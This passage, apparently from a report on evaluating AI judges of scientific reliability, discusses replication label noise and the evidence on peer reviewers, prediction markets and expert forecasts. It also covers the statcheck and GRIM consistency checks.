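Adding replications shrinks the first term in the brackets but not the second. A project with m replications is equivalent to only m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent ones. If ρ is 0.1, the 100 replications in the psychology project are equivalent to about nine independent replications, and SCORE's 274 to about ten.

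Buzbas and Devezer acknowledge that real projects do not follow the model behind these figures. Different teams replicate different claims under different conditions, so a more realistic model gives each replication its own independently drawn φ. The variance is then the ordinary μ(1 − μ)/m, and the 274 replications count as 274 independent results, apart from the overlap between claims from the same paper.

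Another difficulty with the more realistic model is that ρ no longer affects the spread of the results. With one verdict per claim, a 50% success rate could mean that every claim has an even chance of replicating, or that half always replicate and the other half never do. An average rate is therefore weak evidence about any particular finding.

Replications can still test judges. A judge has the papers as well as the list of verdicts. If its forecasts separate the claims that replicate from those that don't, the claims must differ in their chances of replicating. A judge that knew every φ would have an expected Brier score of μ(1 − μ)(1 − ρ), so greater variation between claims lets a good judge show more skill.

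Buzbas and Devezer also analyse Many Labs 4, in which 17 laboratories retested the finding that thinking about their own death increases people's preference for an author who praises their country. One laboratory replicated the finding, and seven found an effect in the original direction. Buzbas and Devezer conclude that nobody can infer the finding's true replication rate from these results.

That seems too pessimistic about the evidence as a whole. The laboratories' effects had a standard deviation of 0.25. Buzbas and Devezer treat this as real variation, although they acknowledge that doing so ignores some uncertainty. With about 93 participants per laboratory, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.21. Even if the verdicts are uninformative, the effect sizes are informative, because the average effect was 0.055, compared with 1.29 in the original study.

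### The best score a judge could get

Label noise limits how high any judge can score. Suppose half of the claims in a test are true and the judge knows which ones. True claims replicate with a probability equal to the replication's power, and false claims replicate 2.5% of the time.

With power of 0.9, the judge predicts success for every true claim and is right 90% of the time. It predicts failure for every false claim and is right 97.5% of the time. Its accuracy is the average of the two, about 94%. To get the best Brier score, it states 0.9 for true claims and 0.025 for false ones, which gives

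½ (0.9 × 0.1) + ½ (0.025 × 0.975) ≈ 0.057

With power of 0.6, the same knowledge is worth much less.

| | Power 0.9 | Power 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy | 94% | 79% |
| AUC | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Best Brier score | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Brier score if the judge states 1 and 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Brier score of always forecasting the base rate | 0.25 | 0.21 |

At the lower power, a judge that knew whether each claim was true and answered with complete confidence would score only slightly better than one that knew only the base rate. To score well, a judge must predict the replication's result, allowing for the chance that the replication misses a real effect.

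Noise also makes the differences between judges look smaller. Suppose an AI system correctly identifies 80% of true claims and 80% of false ones, while experts identify 70% of each. When scored against replication results, the system's ten-point lead shrinks to about nine points if the replications have a power of 0.9, and to about six if they have a power of 0.6. Detecting the six-point lead takes more than twice as many claims as detecting the nine-point lead.

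The highest accuracy a judge could reach on any of the large projects is unknown, because nobody knows which claims are true or how large the true effects are. If confounding and mistakes cause 10% of false claims to replicate, the best accuracy at 0.9 power falls to 90%. But power varies between replications, so a judge that could tell which ones were likely to miss a real effect could beat the maximum calculated from average power. Some of its score would then reflect skill at assessing replications rather than original research.

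### Agreement with reproduction and robustness

SCORE's results discourage combining replication, reproduction and robustness into a less noisy label, because the three don't appear to measure the same underlying quality. In *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) report that the pairwise correlations between them were 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23. They warn that the correlation between reproducibility and robustness is probably wrong, because claims were more likely to get a robustness check if their results had already reproduced. Noise in each measure will also have pulled the correlations towards zero.

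Fields also ranked differently on replication and reproduction. Education had the highest replication rate but the lowest reproduction rate (25%), while economics had the lowest replication rate but nearly the highest reproduction rate (70%). The education figures are very uncertain, but the two rates could diverge because reproduction depends heavily on what the original authors share. The Center for Open Science reports that analysts at least approximately reproduced 91% of papers that shared both data and code, but only 38% of those for which they had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. A failed reproduction can therefore reflect poor records rather than a false finding.

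Most of SCORE's robustness reanalyses reached the original conclusion, but only 34% produced nearly the same effect size, so a tester who used robustness as ground truth would again have to choose what counts as success. A judge needs a separate score on each kind of check because a good record on one may not carry over to the others.

### What replication leaves out

A result can replicate reliably even if its authors have misinterpreted it. Suppose the tutored pupils had volunteered for tutoring and were more motivated than the rest. The claim that tutored pupils get higher marks would then replicate in school records from another city, even if the tutoring did nothing. Replication also can't show whether the exam measures understanding or just practice at exams. Holzmeister and colleagues note that direct replications repeat the original design and analysis, and so inherit any bias in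 them. Conceptual replications, which test the same hypothesis in a different way, are less prone to this problem, but their failures are harder to interpret.

A theory may likewise be right even if a study meant to support it fails to replicate. The 1983 weather study was meant to show that people mistake their current mood for how they feel about their whole lives, but the later surveys did not measure mood. Simonsohn concludes that the weather does not noticeably affect reported life satisfaction, but that the theory about mood could still be right.

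Peer reviewers are supposed to notice confounding and poor measures. If a reviewer gives the tutoring paper a low rating because its pupils were volunteers, and a replication then finds the same gap, a test based on replication will count that sound criticism as a mistake.

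## How well do peer reviewers detect unreliable studies?

The clearest evidence of how well peer reviewers detect faults comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately put errors into a paper and counted how many the reviewers reported. The best-known of these used medical papers and are more than fifteen years old.

### Papers with planted errors

For one of these experiments, published in 1998, William Baxt and colleagues wrote up a fictitious trial in which the drug propranolol relieved migraine. They planted 10 major and 13 minor errors in it and sent it to all 262 reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The 199 who returned a recommendation found about a third of the major errors on average. About two-thirds of the reviewers did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

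In the same year, Fiona Godlee and colleagues at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, reported a similar test. They added eight weaknesses to a paper that the journal had already accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the weaknesses. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports significantly changed this number.

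A later *BMJ* experiment used three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that the 607 reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. The later averages probably overstate how well the full group would have done, because reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors in it than those who stayed.

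The experiment tested the effect of training. After reviewing the first paper, one group attended a full-day workshop, another received a self-teaching package and a third received no training. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) found that the trained groups then caught about three major errors in the second paper, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group. By the third paper, about six months later, the benefit was no longer apparent. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled this trial with three others that tested training, mentoring or feedback, and found no overall effect on the quality of reviews, although the estimate was imprecise.

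Journals usually ask more than one reviewer, which helps. If each reviewer finds 2.58 of nine errors on average, three reviewers chosen at random would together find at most about 5.7, and only if every error were equally easy to spot. In practice, reviewers tend to find the same errors. In all three *BMJ* papers, they most often caught biased randomisation (a faulty method of assigning patients to treatments).

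Individual reviewers also vary a lot. *Keep calm and carry on* gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors around the average of 2.58 for the first paper. Editors seem to have some idea of who the better reviewers are. In a study Callaham published in *JAMA*, reviewers whom editors rated highly reported twice as many flaws in a fictitious manuscript as poorly rated reviewers did. An AI system could therefore beat the average reviewer and still do worse than the reviewers a good editor would choose.

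### Do reviewers stop at a fatal flaw?

A count of reported errors may understate what reviewers noticed. In one of two letters published as *Peer review not yet sunk* (Greenhalgh and Wells, 2015), Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care, recalls reviewing a *BMJ* test paper, apparently the one from 1998, without knowing it was a test. She listed three fatal flaws, told the editors that the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered a fuller review if they wanted one, but they never asked for it. She thinks many reviewers would have done the same. Schroter and colleagues concede that some of their reviewers may have stopped once they had found enough to condemn a paper.

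Reviewers who recommended rejection listed more errors than the rest, which suggests that stopping early was not the main reason for the low counts. In Baxt's experiment, reviewers who recommended rejection reported 39% of the major errors, compared with 30% for those who asked for revisions and 17% for those who recommended acceptance. Similarly, in the *BMJ* experiment, more than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had identified its biased randomisation, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject it.

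Some of the reviewers who recommended rejection may have noticed more flaws than they wrote down, so their counts are best read as minimums. But this doesn't explain the low counts among reviewers who wanted to publish the paper, because they hadn't found a fatal flaw that would give them a reason to stop listing others.

The objection also doesn't apply to the reviewers' recommendations. Reviewers should have recommended rejecting all of these papers, but many did not. In Baxt's experiment, 41% recommended acceptance or revision. Among the untrained *BMJ* reviewers, about a quarter did not recommend rejecting the second and third papers.

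These verdicts also have a weakness, because a reviewer who rejected everything would have got a perfect score. Training raised the share of reviewers who rejected the second paper from 76% to between 84% and 92%, but without a sound paper for comparison, we can't tell whether training made reviewers more discerning or just harsher.

In a 2010 trial by Emerson and colleagues, reviewers for two orthopaedics journals received one of two versions of a paper that differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference. According to *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors, reviewers were more likely to recommend the positive version, gave its methods higher scores and found fewer errors in it. The large replication projects tested almost only positive results, which reviewers may have been least critical of.

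### Do review scores predict replication?

Planted errors test whether reviewers notice visible faults, but a study without visible faults can still fail to replicate. The direct test would be to compare the scores reviewers gave a set of papers before publication with the papers' later replication results. No published study seems to have done this. Most journals keep their reviews confidential, and only a few hundred claims have known replication results.

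Researchers have mostly compared review scores with citations instead. Clancy's *What does peer review know?* surveys this work and concludes that better scores are weakly associated with more citations. The relationship held across about 30,000 submissions to four leading economics journals, even among rejected papers. In a much smaller medical sample, three leading journals rejected the 14 papers that were later cited most. Among 167 articles in a sociology journal, scores had no significant relationship with citations.

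Citations are a poor substitute for replication. *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators* examined 190 studies with replication attempts, 80 of which succeeded, and found that neither a paper's citations nor its journal's average citation rate reliably predicted success. A reviewer who is good at spotting influential papers could therefore still miss unreliable ones.

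Reviews of retracted papers offer a more direct test, since journals often retract papers because their data or results are wrong. *The effectiveness of peer review in identifying issues leading to retractions* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined 260 reviews of 160 papers that journals later retracted for reasons a reviewer might have noticed. Of these reviews, 8% recommended rejection and 49% recommended acceptance or minor revision. About a quarter raised an issue that later led to the retraction, and about a tenth praised the aspect of the paper that turned out to be faulty. Reviewers did better when the paper was close to the subjects they usually reviewed.

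These figures make reviewers look worse than they are, because they leave out papers that journals rejected after a reviewer spotted a serious problem. The sample also covers only reviews that people chose to upload to a website that keeps records of reviewing. And retraction is an incomplete measure of unreliability, because journals retract only a small, unknown share of seriously flawed papers (interview in Retraction Watch, *Which kind of peer review is best for catching fraud?*, 2018).

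A few researchers have rated the quality of published reviews. Arthur, in *Assessment of Errors in Peer Reviews Published With Articles in The BMJ*, rated the reviews of 12 articles and gave them a median of 4.5 out of 5 for handling errors in the studies. Arthur had no independent list of the errors, so the score measures only how well the reviewers satisfied one reader.

The missing study, which would compare peer reviews with replication results, is becoming easier to do because some journals now publish their reviews and AI systems can turn them into data. *Demanding peer review is associated with higher impact in published science* (2026) used four AI models to extract and score the separate criticisms in each paper's review correspondence. Correlations between the models' scores were above 0.65. The study again related reviews to a paper's later impact, but its method could also be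 applied to papers with known replication results.

### The missing rejected papers

Failed replications of peer-reviewed papers show that reviewers let some incorrect results through, and *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection* takes the large number of failures as a sign that reviewers have limited ability to weed out such results. But a replication rate near one half does not mean that reviewers are right half the time, because it leaves out every paper they rejected.

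Imagine two journals that each receive 1,000 manuscripts and publish 200.

| | Journal A | Journal B |
|---|---|---|
| Manuscripts whose claim would replicate | 200 | 500 |
| Of these, accepted | 100 | 100 |
| Manuscripts whose claim would not replicate | 800 | 500 |
| Of these, accepted | 100 | 100 |
| Replication rate of published papers | 50% | 50% |
| Share of all decisions that were right | 80% | 50% |

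If reviewers at Journal A were four times as likely to accept a claim that would replicate as one that would not, and reviewers at Journal B were equally likely to accept either, a replication project that sampled only published papers could still get the same result for both journals.

In general, the odds that a published claim replicates are the odds for submitted claims multiplied by a measure of the reviewers' skill:

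odds among published claims = odds among submitted claims × (acceptance rate of claims that would replicate ÷ acceptance rate of claims that would not)

Replication projects estimate how reliable published studies are. Nobody can work out from this how well reviewers detect unreliable studies without also knowing how reliable the submissions were. The observed replication rate also depends on the statistical power of the replications, which *Can the Replication Rate Tell Us About Publication Bias?* (2022) models for the psychology and economics projects.

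Comparing review scores with replication results among published papers would not fully solve this problem. Papers with very low scores rarely get published, so the remaining scores cover a narrow range, and any correlation with replication will look weaker than it would among all submissions. The correlation could even reverse if editors accept papers with doubtful methods only when the findings are exciting, and exciting findings are less likely to be true. High scores might then predict failure among published papers despite predicting success among submissions. Authors also revise their papers in response to reviews. If a reviewer gives a paper a low score and gets a faulty analysis corrected, that score will count as a mistake if the corrected claim replicates, even though the reviewer was right about the original analysis.

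A few datasets include papers that reviewers had not approved. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* describes SCORE's replications of some claims from preprints (papers posted online before review) about COVID-19. For *Unpacking p-Hacking and Publication Bias*, Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues (2023) obtained rejected manuscripts from the *Journal of Human Resources*, a selective economics journal. They collected more than 20,000 test results from accepted and rejected papers and checked whether results bunched just inside the conventional limits for statistical significance, which would suggest that authors had adjusted their analyses until they got a significant result.

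Accepted papers had about as much bunching as rejected ones, so the review process as a whole did little to filter it out. Editors seemed to filter out some of it when they rejected papers without sending them to reviewers, but reviewers seemed to favor it. Among results close to the 5% limit, those in papers with strongly positive reviews were about eight percentage points more likely to be on the significant side than those in papers with negative reviews. The standard error was five points, so this is weak evidence. A p-value of 0.04 is hardly better evidence than one of 0.06, so preferring the first would not help reviewers pick claims that replicate.

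Brodeur and colleagues also found that about 59% of the rejected manuscripts eventually appeared in other journals. Some of the papers in the replication projects must therefore have been rejected somewhere first. If journals shared their review records, researchers could compare those rejections with the replication results and identify some of the unreliable studies that reviewers had correctly rejected.

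### Three expert baselines

Because the reviewers' own record is missing, tests of AI judges use other experts as the baseline. This changes what a win means.

Journals rely on the reports reviewers write when a paper is submitted. A reviewer reads the draft, typically for about two hours in the *BMJ* training trial, and recommends whether to publish it. That recommendation depends on how novel, important and well written the paper is, as well as how reliable it seems. It doesn't give a probability that the study will replicate, so a tester can calculate an AUC from a set of recommendations but not a Brier score.

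An individual expert forecasting a replication has a narrower task than a peer reviewer. The expert reads a published claim, knowing that someone is going to replicate it, and estimates the probability of success. Forecasters may also learn how large the replication will be, which a reviewer at submission could not know. They do not have to decide whether the paper is interesting or help improve it.

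A pooled forecast combines many experts' forecasts, by averaging them or through a prediction market. For instance, *Replication Markets in the Social and Behavioural Sciences* reports that markets predicted 73% of outcomes correctly and surveys 66%. Averaging has a built-in advantage. If k experts give probabilities pᵢ for a claim with outcome o, and their average is p̄, then

average of the experts' Brier scores = (p̄ − o)² + (1/k) Σ (pᵢ − p̄)²

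The first term on the right is the pooled forecast's own score, and the second is the variance of the experts' forecasts. Suppose three experts say 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and the claim replicates. Their individual scores average 0.22, but their pooled forecast of 0.6 scores 0.16. The pooled forecast never scores worse than the experts do on average, and it scores better whenever they disagree. An AI system could therefore beat the typical expert and still lose to a simple average of a few experts' forecasts.

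Showing that an AI system is better than peer reviewers at spotting unreliable studies requires comparing it with reviewers' reports on the same manuscripts, including rejected ones, and scoring both against the same outcomes. No such dataset seems to exist for replication. Beating individual experts' forecasts would show that the system predicts replications better than a typical expert. Beating pooled forecasts would be stronger evidence, and is necessary to show that the system exceeds the field's collective judgement. It would also make it likely that the system is better than reviewers, but wouldn't prove it, because reviewers and forecasters do different jobs.

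Researchers could run a fairer test without waiting for journals to share their files. They could ask reviewers to review unpublished manuscripts as usual and also estimate the probability that each main claim will replicate, and they could give an AI system the same manuscripts. They could then replicate a random sample of the studies, regardless of what the reviewers recommended.

There is already a baseline for how well reviewers detect planted errors, and an AI system could take the same test. However, Schroter and colleagues put their test papers and descriptions of the deliberate errors on the *BMJ*'s website, so a model may have seen the answers during training.

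## How well do crowds and prediction markets forecast replications?

Nobody has scored peer reviewers against replications, so the best available expert baseline comes from researchers who forecast replication results before anyone knew them. They made their forecasts by betting in prediction markets, answering surveys and discussing claims in small groups.

### How a replication market works

The organisers give each trader tokens, which they later convert into real money. Each study has a contract that pays one token if the study replicates and nothing if it doesn't. A trader who thinks a study has a 70% chance of replicating should buy the contract at any price below 0.70 and sell it at any price above that. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it. Trading stops after about two weeks, and the organisers read the final price as the group's probability that the study will replicate.

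With only a few dozen traders, a buyer might wait days for a seller. An automated market maker solves this problem. It is a program that always offers to buy or sell, and adjusts its price after each trade. The four early markets that Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021) analyse in *Predicting replicability* all used one that set prices by a logarithmic market scoring rule, which the economist Robin Hanson devised. If a trader moves the price from p₀ to p₁, the trader's eventual profit is

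- L × ln(p₁ / p₀) if the study replicates;
- L × ln[(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)] if it does not.

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and L is a number the organisers choose. The larger L is, the more it costs to move the price.

Suppose that L is 10, the price is 0.50, and a trader thinks the study has a 70% chance of replicating. She buys until the price reaches 0.70. Because the price rises as she buys, her 8.47 contracts cost 5.11 tokens, or about 0.60 each. If the study replicates, she collects 8.47 tokens, a profit of 3.36. If it doesn't, she loses the 5.11 tokens she spent. By her estimate, her expected profit is 0.7 × 3.36 − 0.3 × 5.11 = 0.82 tokens. It would have been 0.61 if she had stopped at a price of 0.60, and 0.54 if she had continued to 0.80. Her expected profit is highest when she moves the price to the probability she believes is correct.

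If a second trader then thinks the chance is only 55%, he can bet against the study until the price falls to 0.55. He gains 4.05 tokens if the study fails to replicate and loses 2.41 if it replicates. If nobody else trades, the market's forecast is 0.55.

A market's final price only approximates what the group believes, because traders have limited tokens and may dislike risk. For example, someone who is sure of the answer but has few tokens left cannot move the price far. Traders can also be computer programs. Chakravorti (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, reports that markets with both people and programs mostly matched or beat markets with programs alone.

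### Surveys and group discussion

A survey is simpler than a prediction market. In the four early projects, the traders gave a private probability for each study before trading, with no reward for accuracy, and the organisers averaged the answers. Survey respondents learn nothing from each other, while traders can infer something about what others think from the price, but not why they think it.

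The repliCATS project, which a team at the University of Melbourne ran for SCORE, lets participants see each other's reasons. Fraser, Bush and colleagues (2023) describe the procedure in *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation*:

1. Each participant reads the claim and the paper, then privately writes down a lowest plausible probability of replication, a highest plausible probability and a best estimate, with reasons.
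2. The group, usually four to seven people, sees everyone's estimates and reasons and discusses them.
3. Each participant makes a second private estimate.
4. The organisers combine the second estimates with a formula.

The participants never have to agree on an answer, which is meant to stop them from following the most confident person in the group. The formula that combines their forecasts can be a plain average, or give more weight to people who seem likely to forecast well, such as those who offered a wider range of reasons. The project's dataset, *repliCATS-SCORE*, contains the results of 38 such formulas.

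In an early test on 25 claims, the pooled forecasts were 84% accurate and had an AUC of 0.94. This is weak evidence of forecasting skill because the replication results were already public, and Fraser and colleagues expected some participants to know them.

### The first four markets

Anna Dreber and colleagues ran the first of these markets alongside the 2015 psychology project. Similar markets followed for the experimental economics project, Many Labs 2 and the *Nature* and *Science* experiments. The last column of the table shows how often someone would have been right if they had known in advance whether success or failure would be more common and predicted that outcome for every study.

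| Project | Studies forecast | Market correct | Survey correct | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology (2015) | 40 | 70% | 58% | 63% |
| Experimental economics (2016) | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Many Labs 2 (2018) | 24 | 75% | 67% | 54% |
| *Nature* and *Science* (2018) | 21 | 86% | 86% | 62% |

In psychology, the market was right about only three more studies than a forecaster who always predicted failure would have been, and the survey was right about two fewer. In economics, neither method beat predicting that every study would replicate. The forecasters did much better on the *Nature* and *Science* experiments. That may be because these replications had more power and so produced fewer wrong labels, but with only 21 studies, luck could also explain much of the improvement.

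Gordon and colleagues pooled all 103 studies. Market prices averaged 0.63, but only 49% of the studies replicated. Because the traders were too optimistic, their predictions of failure were much more reliable than their predictions of success. Only three of the 31 studies with prices below 0.5 replicated, while about a third of the other 72 failed. Some of those failures may have been true effects that the psychology and economics replications lacked the statistical power to detect.

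The markets were more accurate than the surveys (73% versus 66%), but the difference was not statistically significant. Their average absolute error, which is the average gap between the stated probability and the outcome, was significantly smaller (0.384 versus 0.423). But unlike the Brier score, absolute error rewards exaggeration. If a study has a 70% chance of replicating, a forecaster who says 0.7 has an expected error of 0.42, while one who says 1 has an expected error of 0.30. Market prices were more extreme than survey averages, so this probably explains some of the markets' advantage in absolute error.

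The Brier score gives a fairer comparison. The averages, spreads and correlations that Gordon and colleagues report imply Brier scores of about 0.19 for the markets and 0.21 for the surveys. Forecasting the base rate every time would have scored 0.25. The markets still look slightly better, but a simple survey of the same people captures most of the same information.

### Forecasting 3,000 papers

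SCORE's organizers wanted forecasts for 3,000 papers, far more than anyone could replicate. In a prediction market, a contract on a study that nobody replicates never pays out. According to Liu, Gordon and colleagues (2020) in *Replication Markets*, SCORE's other forecasting team worried that traders would therefore concentrate on the claims they expected someone to test and neglect the rest. One of the team's remedies was to reward survey answers with a surrogate scoring rule, which uses other participants' answers in place of the missing outcome.

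Trading was also thin, at least in the first round, when 218 people made 1,729 trades on 300 claims, or fewer than six per claim. The earlier markets had averaged 76 trades per study, and Gordon and colleagues estimate that it took 69 trades for the forecasts to make 90% of their eventual improvement.

Another remedy is a decision market, which uses market prices to choose which studies to replicate. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) invited social scientists to trade on whether 41 online experiments from *PNAS*, a leading general science journal, would replicate. The 162 traders knew that the team would replicate the 12 studies with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two picked at random from the other 17. To give traders a reason to bet on those 17, the market paid 8.5 times the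 usual amount for bets on them if the study was picked.

Ten of the 12 highest-priced studies replicated (83%), compared with four of the 12 lowest-priced (33%). If we treat high prices as predictions of success and low prices as predictions of failure, the traders were right about 18 of the 24 studies (75%). They would probably have done worse on all 41 studies, because the design left out most of the ones they were unsure about.

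In *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (2026), Fallon Mody and colleagues scored the predictions of both SCORE teams, Replication Markets and repliCATS, against 37 high-powered replications. The median AUC was 0.76 for each method. Median accuracy was 73% for Replication Markets and 68% for repliCATS, but 37 outcomes are too few to show which method is better.

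These figures are medians because each team could turn its participants' answers into forecasts in several ways. Accuracy ranged from 68% to 76% for Replication Markets and from 59% to 78% for repliCATS, depending on the pooling method. The Center for Open Science's announcement reports the best figures, 76% and 78%. The medians are a fairer baseline because nobody could have known beforehand which method would do best on these claims.

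### A weaker result for classic studies

Forecasters did less well in Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*. Students and early-career researchers replicated the studies, mostly well-cited classics of social psychology and decision-making, with at least 95% power to detect the original effect. The organisers gave each trader $50 to bet with, and 40 to 48 people traded on the average study.

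Sixteen of the 28 studies replicated (57%), but the market prices implied that 70% would. The market and the survey were each right about 18 studies (64%). Market prices had a correlation of 0.43 with the outcomes, compared with 0.58 in the pooled data from the earlier markets and 0.26 for the survey. The market's Brier score was 0.22 and the survey's was 0.24. Predicting 57% for every study would have scored about 0.245, so the survey barely improved on that baseline and the market did only a little better.

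The correlation has a wide confidence interval (0.07 to 0.69), so the forecasters may have been just as skilled as earlier ones. Eight of the forecasts were also unusually complicated, because success required a certain number of separate results to replicate. Chandrashekar and colleagues conclude that forecasts should complement replications rather than replace them.

### Does expertise help?

*Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* tested whether experienced participants forecast better than beginners when both used the repliCATS procedure. The experienced participants were mostly doctoral students and early-career researchers, with an average of eight publications. The beginners were undergraduates at a US university. The experienced group averaged 11.9 out of 22 on a quiz about statistics and research methods, and the beginners averaged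 6.6.

SCORE teams completed 29 adequately powered replications of the claims, and 19 succeeded, so someone who predicted that every claim would replicate would have been right 66% of the time. After discussion, the experienced participants' individual forecasts were right 61% of the time and the beginners' 69%. This is evidence against a large advantage for experience, but it is not good evidence that beginners are better, because the two groups' probabilities were almost equally close to the outcomes. Quiz scores did not predict individual accuracy either.

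Discussion affected beginners and experienced participants differently. When the organisers pooled the estimates within each discussion group, accuracy rose from 59% to 66% for beginners and fell from 69% to 64% for experienced participants. Beginners changed their estimates more, perhaps because they had more to learn from each other.

The experienced participants knew about research methods but not necessarily about the papers' subjects, such as COVID-19 humour in Italy. They may also have had trouble with claims that teams tested on existing data. On replications with newly collected data, their pooled forecasts after discussion were 72% accurate, compared with 63% for the beginners, though this comparison covers only 16 claims.

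Specialist knowledge did not help in a small study of cancer biology, which the COVID-19 paper also describes. The forecasters had published similar work and averaged about 90 papers each. They correctly predicted only 30% of the time whether a mouse experiment would produce a significant effect in the original direction. None of the five experiments replicated, so the result shows that these specialists were too optimistic, but not whether they could tell experiments that would replicate from those that wouldn't.

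People without specialist training can also do better than chance. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues asked 233 people without a PhD in psychology to predict whether 27 well-known findings would replicate, based on short descriptions. Those who saw only the descriptions were right 59% of the time, compared with 67% for those who were also told how strong the original evidence was.

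The findings came from Many Labs 2 and the *Nature* and *Science* project, where markets were right about 36 of 45 studies, or 80%. This suggests that researchers predict replications somewhat better than laypeople, but the comparison exaggerates their advantage because a market pools dozens of opinions, while Hoogeveen and colleagues' figures are for individual answers.

### How much can a p-value predict by itself?

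Laypeople improved when they learned the strength of the evidence, so experts may owe much of their success to the same information. Gordon and colleagues found that 74% of studies with an original p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of the rest. These rates imply that someone who predicted success whenever the p-value was 0.005 or less, and failure otherwise, would have correctly predicted 75 of the 103 results, as many as the markets did.

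Market prices correlated more strongly with the replication outcomes (0.58) than the yes-or-no rule based on the p-value did (0.46). This is partly because prices can express degrees of confidence, but the traders probably also had information beyond the p-value.

A market on the COVID-19 preprints used a p-value rule to set its starting prices. The starting prices were correct for 76% of the 29 claims, and the final prices for 69%. The difference is only two claims, so trading may not have made the forecasts worse, but there is no sign that it improved them.

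Forecasters have also struggled without an original p-value. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* describes a market and a survey on 22 hypotheses from another US defence research programme. The studies were new tests rather than direct replications, and both the market and the survey were right only half the time. With so few hypotheses and only 39 participants, the failure could have other causes, but it fits the view that forecasters rely heavily on the original statistics.

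### Expectations about a whole field

Forecasters can also misjudge the overall replication rate. The early markets overestimated it by about 14 percentage points, while a recent group of experts seems to have underestimated it. The organisation Clearer Thinking runs Transparent Replications, a project that repeats studies from recent papers picked at random from top psychology journals. According to Clearer Thinking's *Three Surprises From Attempting To Replicate Recent Studies in Top Psychology Journals*, the psychologists it surveyed expected 55% of such studies to replicate. Of the first 12 studies the project repeated, ten (83%) replicated completely or mostly.

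With only twelve studies, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 98%, so the experts' 55% could still be correct. The project also counts a study as a success if most of its main findings replicate, which differs slightly from the usual criterion. But psychology journals have changed their standards since the studies in the older projects were published, and experts who remember those projects' results may be slow to adjust.

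This kind of mistake does not affect AUC, but it raises the Brier score by the square of the average error. An error of 14 points adds about 0.02, and one of 28 points adds about 0.08. An AI judge could therefore get a better Brier score than the experts just by estimating the current base rate more accurately, even if it were no better at telling which studies are unreliable.

### The numbers to beat

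To do better than a typical individual forecaster, an AI judge might need to be right only a little more than 60% of the time. The pooled forecasts set a higher standard:

| Measure | Pooled human forecasts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.76 | SCORE, both methods (37 claims) |
| Accuracy | 73% | Early markets (103 studies) and Replication Markets in SCORE (37 claims) |
| Brier score | About 0.19 | Early markets (103 studies) |
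| Brier score | 0.22 | Market on classic studies (28 studies) |

These are only rough targets, since market accuracy ranged from 61% to 86% depending on which studies the markets covered. A fair test would give an AI system and the experts the same claims and the same information.

An AI system should also have to beat a rule that predicts replication from the original p-value alone. Matching the early markets' 73% accuracy would not be enough, because that rule would have been at least as accurate.

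## What can statcheck, GRIM and similar checks prove about a paper?

A rule based only on the original p-value predicts replication about as well as expert markets do, so it matters whether papers report their p-values correctly. Many don't, and readers can show this without the authors' data because some of the numbers in a paper determine others. Several simple programs check whether these numbers contradict each other.

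### Recomputing p-values

Psychologists usually report a test in the format of the American Psychological Association (APA), for example "t(28) = 1.50, p < .05". Here t is the test statistic, which measures how far the data depart from the null hypothesis, and 28 is the degrees of freedom, which depends mainly on the sample size. Together they determine the p-value. statcheck, a free program by Sacha Epskamp and Michèle Nuijten, uses this to check published results. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, describe its four steps:

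1. It converts the article to plain text.
2. It finds the t, F, r, χ² and Z tests written in APA format.
3. It recomputes each p-value from the test statistic and degrees of freedom, assuming a two-sided test, which counts effects in either direction.
4. It flags an inconsistency if the two p-values don't match, and a gross inconsistency if the mismatch moves the result across the 0.05 line.

The two-sided p-value for t(28) = 1.50 is about 0.14, so "p < .05" is a gross inconsistency.

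Before it flags a result, statcheck allows for rounding and for one-sided tests. A t of 2.0 with 28 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of 0.055, but a reported 2.0 could have been rounded from anything between 1.95 and 2.05. A t of 2.05 gives 0.0498, so statcheck accepts "p < .05". A one-sided test halves the p-value if the effect is in the predicted direction. If the article contains "one-tailed", "one-sided" or "directional", statcheck accepts any result that would be correct for a one-sided test. Neither allowance would make "p < .05" acceptable for t(28) = 1.50, because rounding hardly changes its p-value of 0.14 and half of that is still 0.07.

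### Impossible means

GRIM (granularity-related inconsistency of means), devised by Nick Brown and James Heathers, checks averages of whole-number data, such as ratings from 1 to 7. Suppose a paper reports that 28 people gave an average rating of 5.19. Multiplying 5.19 by 28 gives 145.32, but whole-number ratings must add up to a whole number. The nearest totals, 145 and 146, give averages of 5.18 and 5.21 to two decimals, so 28 such ratings cannot average 5.19.

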